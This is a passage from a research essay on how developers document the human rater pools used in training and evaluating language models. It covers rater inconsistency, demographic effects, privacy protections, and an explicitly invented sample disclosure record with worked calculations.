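The more inconsistent raters were also more permissive, giving harm scores about 13 points lower than raters with below-average inconsistency. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer that never measures consistency might therefore train its model on a more permissive standard than its most consistent raters would support.

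The 18.6 percent of original labels that changed were not necessarily wrong, since removing raters at random would also change some verdicts where the vote was close. The link between consistency and strictness may partly result from how consistency is measured, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Some raters may also have had good reason to score two similar prompts differently, in which case filtering could remove people with moderate or nuanced views and leave those who find everything dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such filtering produces a better model.

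Inconsistent answers can also hide real differences between groups. Suppose 70 percent of one group and 50 percent of another believe a reply is harmful, but a fifth of all answers are coin tosses. The observed figures would be 66 and 50 percent, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 16. If one group answered more carelessly than the other, the noise could instead create a misleading difference. Ghafouri and colleagues found little sign of that, as demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. A developer therefore could not solve the problem by recruiting different kinds of people and would have to show raters some items twice.

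### Which traits matter for which tasks

The evidence is strongest for ethnicity in judgments of offensiveness and safety, and it comes almost entirely from the United States.

| Trait | Task with the best evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Judging offensive or unsafe text | Few raters from most minority groups |
| Expertise | Applying a company's safety policy | The experts studied also wrote the guidelines |
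| Politics | Judging emotional awareness and sensitivity | One study, of replies to prompts about gender |
| Country | Choosing between chatbots | Country is mixed up with topic and language |
| Sex | Judging toxicity and stereotypes in text about gender | Little difference on most other tasks |
| Age | Judging helpfulness | Patterns vary between studies |
| Language | None of these studies isolates it | Most raters worked only in English |

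A trait seems to matter most when the text concerns people who have it. Ali and colleagues found a sex difference for text about gender, while Occhipinti and colleagues found almost none for ordinary emails and comments. Homan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2022 study by Sap and co-authors, in which raters' backgrounds were more closely linked to their judgments of anti-Black posts than of vulgar ones. A pool with the same demographic table may therefore be adequate for rating emails but not for rating jokes about immigrants.

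The evidence that a rater's age matters is weaker. In the study by Ali and colleagues, raters aged 51 to 60 found replies less helpful than those under 31 did, but age did not consistently affect ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness. The models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested also differed in which age groups they matched best.

Evidence on language is lacking because of how researchers recruit raters. PRISM accepted only English speakers, and Orlikowski and colleagues used only English text rated by Americans. When raters worked in several languages, language usually varied with country. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking bilingual people to rate the same replies in both languages.

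Attitudes may predict ratings better than any of the demographic traits. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2024 study of sexist text in which raters' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics, and Occhipinti and colleagues cite similar evidence on raters' values. A developer that wants to know why its raters disagree about a religious joke would probably learn more by asking about their religious beliefs than their age. The question about belief is also more intrusive, and some raters will refuse to answer it.

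## A disclosure record for rater pools, item by item

Most of the medical reporting devices could help readers judge a rater pool, but few would work unchanged.

| Medical device | Does it transfer? | Main change for rater pools |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Yes, for a small core | Give each group's share of the labels as well as of the raters |
| "If collected" exception | No | State whether the developer asked and, if not, why |
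| Public registry | Partly | Use it for published datasets; put a summary of private pools in the model's documentation |
| Registration in advance | For evaluations only | Fix the plan before testing and publish it with the result |
| Stated target population | Yes | Allow "none" where raters apply company policy |
| Enrolment goals | For pools that stand for the public | Set goals for labels, and explain any shortfall |
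| Results by group | Where groups are large enough | Compare groups on the same outputs |
| Penalties | Not the FDA's | Rely on customers and conferences |

### How raters differ from trial participants

Raters judge on behalf of other people, and a developer can change their judgments by changing the instructions. A drug's effect on blood pressure, by contrast, usually doesn't depend on whether the patient agrees with the drug's maker. As Coyne notes, OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. They used 75 percent agreement with their own answers as a soft cutoff in choosing raters. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told raters to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. These two pools would supply different information even if their demographic tables were identical.

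Selection can make a balanced table misleading. Suppose a developer tests applicants against its own answers, and three-quarters of group A pass but only a quarter of group B. The developer can still fill half the pool from group B by testing more applicants. The table will look balanced, even though everyone chosen from group B already tended to agree with the developer. Coyne warns that a developer could present such a pool as independent and so appear to shift responsibility for the model's behaviour onto the raters.

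Once a trial stops enrolling, its baseline table describes a fixed group of people, whereas a vendor may add and drop raters every month. Zhang and colleagues collected their data in two waves, in spring and autumn 2025, and used the second to recruit people from groups that the first had largely missed, so a table from the spring would have described a noticeably different pool. A developer should therefore describe the people whose ratings are in a particular version of a dataset, not the vendor's current workforce.

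The same person may also rate differently under different conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distressing material could shift what raters prefer. If many raters worked under the same strain, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels would not cancel out the shift. They have not yet tested this hypothesis, but Lambert also lists the effect of repetitive rating on preferences as an open question. Nobody can investigate either effect in existing datasets without rater codes, workloads and hours, which developers often leave out.

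### Fixed fields and missing answers

Fixed fields made trial reports much easier to compare. The registry's *Baseline Characteristics Template* (2017) has a row for each US racial category, a row for "Unknown or Not Reported" and space to count participants by country. The row for unknown answers is important because it shows how much data is missing. In the tables for Community Alignment, the age bands for French raters add up to only 88 percent, and no row accounts for the rest.

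AI developers already have a format that could hold such fields. Croissant is a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets, and MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) extends it to cover responsible AI. The extension includes fields for rater demographics, the number of labels per item, the rating platform and any software that supplied labels. But the demographics field accepts free text, so a developer could fill it in with anything from "diverse crowdworkers" to a full breakdown by age and country.

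Limiting the fixed fields to a small core mostly addresses the possible objection that they treat the same traits as important for every task and encourage developers to collect personal data they don't need. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that every paper report recruitment, numbers of raters and items, training, language proficiency, expertise, pay, quality control and guidelines. They reserve age, gender, country and political orientation for subjective or socially sensitive tasks. Cahan and Anand proposed a similar division for trials, with a uniform core and optional additions.

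The "if collected" exception would undermine even a well-designed core, because a developer could comply by not collecting the information. Readers would then get disclosures like that of *SocialPersona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised chatbots, which recruited students at its creators' own university, paid them 50 yuan an hour and collected no personal information about them.

This example also provides the best argument for the exception, because data that nobody collects cannot leak. Some of the students checked whether a social media timeline supported a stated interest, and their ethnicity probably mattered little for that task. The description of recruitment already shows that the students came from one university. A better rule would require developers to report what they or their vendors must know anyway, such as how they recruited and paid raters, and to state whether they asked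 about anything else. If they did not ask about a trait that might matter, they should explain why.

### A public registry and plans made in advance

A registry works well for trials partly because each trial has a beginning, an end and a responsible sponsor. A published dataset is similar enough that a public archive can store its rater record alongside it. Journals and conferences can encourage this. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced that datasets submitted to that track must include responsible-AI information in their Croissant files. The announcement mentions limitations, biases and intended use, but not raters, so the conference would need to add a requirement for rater information.

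Private pools are harder to register. One pool may supply data for several models, and a developer may mix the pool's labels with older data, so it would be hard to match entries to models. Developers may also argue that a public entry would help competitors hire their raters or copy their methods. That is a reasonable argument for keeping vendor names and some guidelines confidential, but the number of raters in each country would reveal much less. A developer could publish those numbers with the model's other documentation and show the rest to an outside evaluator.

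Registering trials in advance makes it harder for sponsors to hide disappointing results or choose a new main outcome after seeing the data. A developer that pays people to compare its model with a rival faces the same temptation. Suppose the two models are equally good and the developer runs the comparison with five separate pools of raters. If each pool has a 2.5 percent chance of producing a significant result in the developer's favour, the chance that at least one does is about 12 percent (1 − 0.975⁵). The developer could then publish only that result.

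Advance registration would suit evaluations that support a public claim. The developer would record the planned pool, comparison model, main question and analysis before collecting ratings. Public registration might reveal an unreleased model, but a developer could file a sealed, dated plan with a third party and publish it with the result. Registration would not catch a developer that ran extra tests without registering them unless readers learned to distrust unregistered claims.

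Registration makes much less sense for training data. Developers use early batches to find unclear instructions, then revise them and recruit different people. A plan fixed before the first batch would either prevent useful corrections or be out of date within weeks.

### Target populations, goals and results by group

Stating the target population is among the easiest and most useful practices to borrow from clinical trial reporting. A pool of young American graduates is a poor sample of the public but a sensible one for testing a tool for American students. Nayeem and Rafiei audited 16 benchmarks and image collections and found that all mentioned an intended user or use, but none in a form that others could inspect. They distinguish the people who supply a benchmark's content and judgments from the people whose needs its scores should represent. For instance, a model's answers to medical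 exam questions do not by themselves show how well it would serve doctors in different kinds of clinic.

Developers of general-purpose chatbots might say that their target population is everyone, or that they do not know who their users are. They can still state the purpose of each dataset and admit that they lack user figures. Where raters apply company policy, the right entry for target population may be "none", with a link to the policy.

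Enrolment goals depend on that entry, since they make sense only if raters represent the public. Zhang and colleagues show that such goals are useful but hard to meet. They gave their vendor targets based on each country's generative AI users, except for ethnicity, where they used national figures. The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but fewer people in some groups took part. In India, 69 percent of the raters were men. Raters over 55 often needed help by video call to use the rating tool, and requiring some English made it harder to recruit people with less education.

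The team published these shortfalls, so other developers can see where to spend money next time. A simpler tool might recruit more older people than a stricter target would. Goals can also lead to tokenism if a developer hires 50 people from a neglected group but gives each a handful of items and leaves most of the work to everyone else. Setting goals for labels as well as raters would prevent that. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) also warn in *CrowdWorkSheets* that recruitment in the name of inclusion can exploit marginalised people, so a goal should not become a reason to give them the most distressing material.

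Reporting results by group carries over well from clinical trials to rater pools in one respect, because people from every group can judge the same outputs. The developer should report the number of raters behind each comparison, as well as the number of labels. It should also publish comparisons that show no difference between groups, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did.

Reporting results by group could encourage stereotypes or lead a developer to adjust its model to a chance difference. Including only comparisons planned in advance, with margins of error, would reduce both risks. The meaning of a difference also depends on the raters' instructions. A gap between countries may reflect a real difference in taste if raters gave their own opinions, but if they were all supposed to apply the same policy, it may show that the policy is unclear.

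### Penalties without an approving regulator

No US or EU regulator approves general-purpose models before release the way the FDA approves drugs, so no regulator can refuse an application because its rater table is incomplete. Copying the FDA's other penalties would probably do little to enforce disclosure, since the agency has never fined a sponsor for failing to submit results to the trial registry.

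Customers and conferences have more practical influence. A bank buying a chatbot could withhold part of the payment until it receives a rater record. A conference could decline to review a human evaluation that lacked one. The NeurIPS organisers took a milder approach to their new requirement, saying they would flag incomplete submissions during review.

Developers will sometimes need information that only the vendor has, so they should ask for it in the contract. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) includes useful questions about how vendors set pay and whether they check pay rates by timing the whole task. A small developer may have little bargaining power over a large vendor, but standard questions would make it easier for many customers to ask for the same information.

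If heavy duties and strict penalties applied only when developers used human raters, developers might also replace more of them with AI judges, which have no age or country to report. A rater record should therefore cover every source of judgments, including models.

### Categories that do not travel

The registry's racial categories follow US government practice and would fit many rater pools badly. Zhang and colleagues used different categories in each country:

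| Country | Categories for ethnicity in Community Alignment |
|---|---|
| Brazil | White, brown or mixed, Black, yellow, Indigenous, prefer not to say |
| France | Immigrant, non-immigrant |
| India | Indo-Aryan, Dravidian, other |
| Italy | Includes Italian and foreign national |

These categories measure different things, so adding the figures into one "minority share" for the whole pool would be meaningless. Indo-Aryan and Dravidian are language families, while a foreign national in Italy may have the same ethnic background as an Italian. The team used these substitutes for ethnicity partly because official data on ethnicity in France, Italy and India are limited or do not exist.

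A developer could instead use each country's own categories, let raters describe themselves in their own words and publish no international total. This loses some of the comparability that fixed fields should provide, but researchers could still compare two Brazilian pools and would avoid falsely matching Brazilian categories with US ones. Díaz and colleagues take a similar approach in an invented case study of a dataset of toxic tweets. The team in the case study sets a minimum share of raters over 65 but no minimum for any racial group, because its raters come from several regions.

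### Privacy and risks to workers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. An organisation may use this data only under one of the law's exceptions, such as explicit consent. Age and country of residence are not special categories, but the GDPR's ordinary rules still protect them. If names are replaced with codes, the GDPR still applies to anyone who can match the codes to the names.

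Consent must be freely given, which is hard to guarantee when a rater depends on the vendor for future work. Díaz and colleagues cite reports that Amazon's crowdwork platform suspended workers who had criticised the company. Workers with that experience may doubt that they can safely decline a personal question. Some answers could also expose them to serious harm, for example if a vendor asks about sexual orientation in a country that punishes same-sex relationships.

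To reduce these risks, developers should have raters answer for themselves, after telling them how the data will be stored and published, and offer "prefer not to say" on every personal question. The vendor should promise that answers will not affect work or pay, and preferably let a separate organisation run the survey so that supervisors never see individual answers. The survey should leave out questions that the planned analysis doesn't need.

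Analysis by group requires linking raters' demographic answers to their ratings. In the case study by Díaz and colleagues, the team asks for demographic data to study disagreement between groups, but takes steps to stop anyone linking responses to those data. The team could do both only by deleting the link after the analysis or storing it securely. A separate organisation could hold the link, run the planned comparisons and give the developer only the totals.

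### Hiding small groups properly

Even totals can identify people. In the Community Alignment tables, 0.1 percent of the 1,192 Indian raters gave their gender as "other", which is about one person. A colleague who knew that person might be able to find their row in a dataset that lists raters individually and read all their choices.

Suppose a developer does not report any group of fewer than ten raters, and three of its 400 raters described themselves as non-binary.

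| Gender | Collected | Smallest group hidden | Groups merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 188 | 188 | 188 |
| Men | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Non-binary | 3 | Hidden | 22, with those who declined |
| Declined to answer | 19 | 19 | Included above |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Hiding only the smallest group's figure doesn't work, because a reader can subtract the others from 400. Merging that group with the people who declined gives a group of 22 and protects the three people in it, but readers can no longer tell whether the pool had any non-binary raters or exactly how many people declined.

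Breaking the figures down further creates more small groups. If the pool's 50 British raters include seven aged 45 to 59 and two aged 60 or over, merging these bands still leaves only nine people. The developer could instead report everyone aged 30 or over as one group. It would also have to check the other tables, since a reader might recover the number of British raters in a merged band by subtracting every other country's figure from the band's overall total.

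Frequent updates allow the same trick. If the merged group grows from 22 to 23 in a month when only one person joined, colleagues learn something about that person's answer. Publishing one table for each dataset version, after many raters have joined or left, makes this harder. A minimum count of ten doesn't guarantee privacy either. If all 12 raters in one town gave the same religion, publishing that result would reveal each rater's religion.

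### A record for an invented pool

The following record describes a pool of 400 people who made 60,000 comparisons for an English-language chatbot. The pool, developer, vendors and figures are all invented. In each comparison, one person chose between two replies, and that choice counts as one label.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn which replies users prefer for help with writing and planning |
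| Target population | Adults who use the chatbot in English; country shares come from user accounts |
| Dates | 2 March to 10 April 2026; dataset version 1.2 |
| Recruitment | 650 people applied, 430 passed a screening test and the developer removed 30 for careless work, along with their labels |
| Vendors | Vendor A supplied the 220 raters in the US, UK and "other" countries; Vendor B supplied the 180 in the Philippines and India |
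| Language | English for all tasks; first language of 212 raters; the other 188 passed a reading test |
| Training | Three paid hours, including 25 practice comparisons |
| Average pay per hour, including training | US $24, UK $21, India $7, Philippines $6, other countries $12 |
| Average rating time per person | 24 hours in the Philippines, 4 to 6 hours elsewhere |
| Guidelines | Published in full; raters gave their own opinions except on dangerous requests, where company policy applied (8 percent of labels) |
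| Disagreement | Five people judged each of 3,000 pairs of replies: they split 5–0 on 31 percent, 4–1 on 38 percent and 3–2 on 31 percent; the developer kept every label |
| Missing data | 28 people declined to give their age; 22 declined to give their gender or belonged to a group too small to publish; raters skipped a further 1,500 comparisons |
| Questions not asked | Ethnicity, religion and politics, because the tasks did not concern them and the planned analysis did not need them |
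| AI raters | One model made another 140,000 comparisons; the developer published its exact version, settings and instructions; it matched the human majority on 74 percent of the 3,000 shared pairs |

The record also needs a table by country:

| Country | Raters | Share of raters | Labels | Share of labels | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 100 | 25% | 36,000 | 60% | 5% |
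| United States | 140 | 35% | 12,000 | 20% | 50% |
| India | 80 | 20% | 6,000 | 10% | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 12.5% | 4,200 | 7% | 15% |
| Other | 30 | 7.5% | 1,800 | 3% | 5% |

The United States had the most raters, but raters in the Philippines had the most influence because they supplied an average of 360 labels each, compared with 80 elsewhere. Suppose raters in the Philippines preferred the shorter of two replies 70 percent of the time, and raters elsewhere did so 45 percent of the time. The shorter reply would win 60 percent of all labels. It would win 51 percent if every rater had equal influence, and 46 percent if the developer weighted the labels to match users. A reward model trained on the unweighted labels would learn to favour shorter replies, although the weighted figures suggest that most users want longer ones.

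The uneven workload also makes the dataset less informative. If lasting differences between raters account for a tenth of the variation in labels, the 60,000 labels are equivalent to about 2,300 independent ones. If every rater had labeled the same number of items, they would be equivalent to about 3,800. Weighting would raise the figure from 2,300 to about 2,900 because it limits the influence of the 100 people who produced most of the labels, although weighting often reduces precision in other datasets.

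Other entries help a reader interpret the gap between countries. Vendor practice is an unlikely explanation, because raters in India worked for the same vendor as those in the Philippines but answered like the Americans. Fatigue is more plausible, because the raters in the Philippines worked more than four times as long as the others, and tired raters might well prefer shorter responses. The developer could check this by comparing each rater's first few hours of ratings with their last few.

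Pay also needs to be reported separately for each recruitment source, because a single average might not describe any group's pay. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the data company Snorkel AI typically paid the raters it recruited $100 to $150 an hour, while others took part through their law firms' pro bono work for no extra pay.

According to the entry on AI raters, people made only 30 percent of the 200,000 comparisons. The AI judge's 74 percent agreement with the human majority is hard to interpret by itself, since people often disagreed with one another. The developer should also report whether the AI judge agreed with raters from some countries more than others.

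### Comparison with existing proposals

Much of this record comes from earlier proposals, each of which covers some items better than others. CrowdWorkSheets is better at drawing out a developer's reasons, such as which perspectives the developer sought or screened out. But its open questions make vague answers easy. In Díaz and colleagues' invented case study, the team reports "decent representation among marginalized groups", though it also promises to release detailed figures with the dataset.

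Partnership on AI recommends that companies state what shares of their workers they hire directly, engage as contractors or find through vendors and platforms. It also asks companies what information they hold about workers and how they protect it. A fuller version of the invented record should include both. Kunilovskaya and colleagues give the most useful list for AI raters, covering the exact model, instructions, settings and checks on the model's answers. Nayeem and Rafiei's six-field checklist covers the target population in more detail, but it concerns benchmarks and has no separate field for AI raters.

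None of these proposals includes each group's share of the labels in its main list, though that was the most revealing figure in the invented record. Developers could add it without asking raters any new personal questions, since paying raters usually requires vendors to know where they live and how much work they did. MLCommons could make room for these figures in Croissant by adding numeric fields for raters and labels by country.
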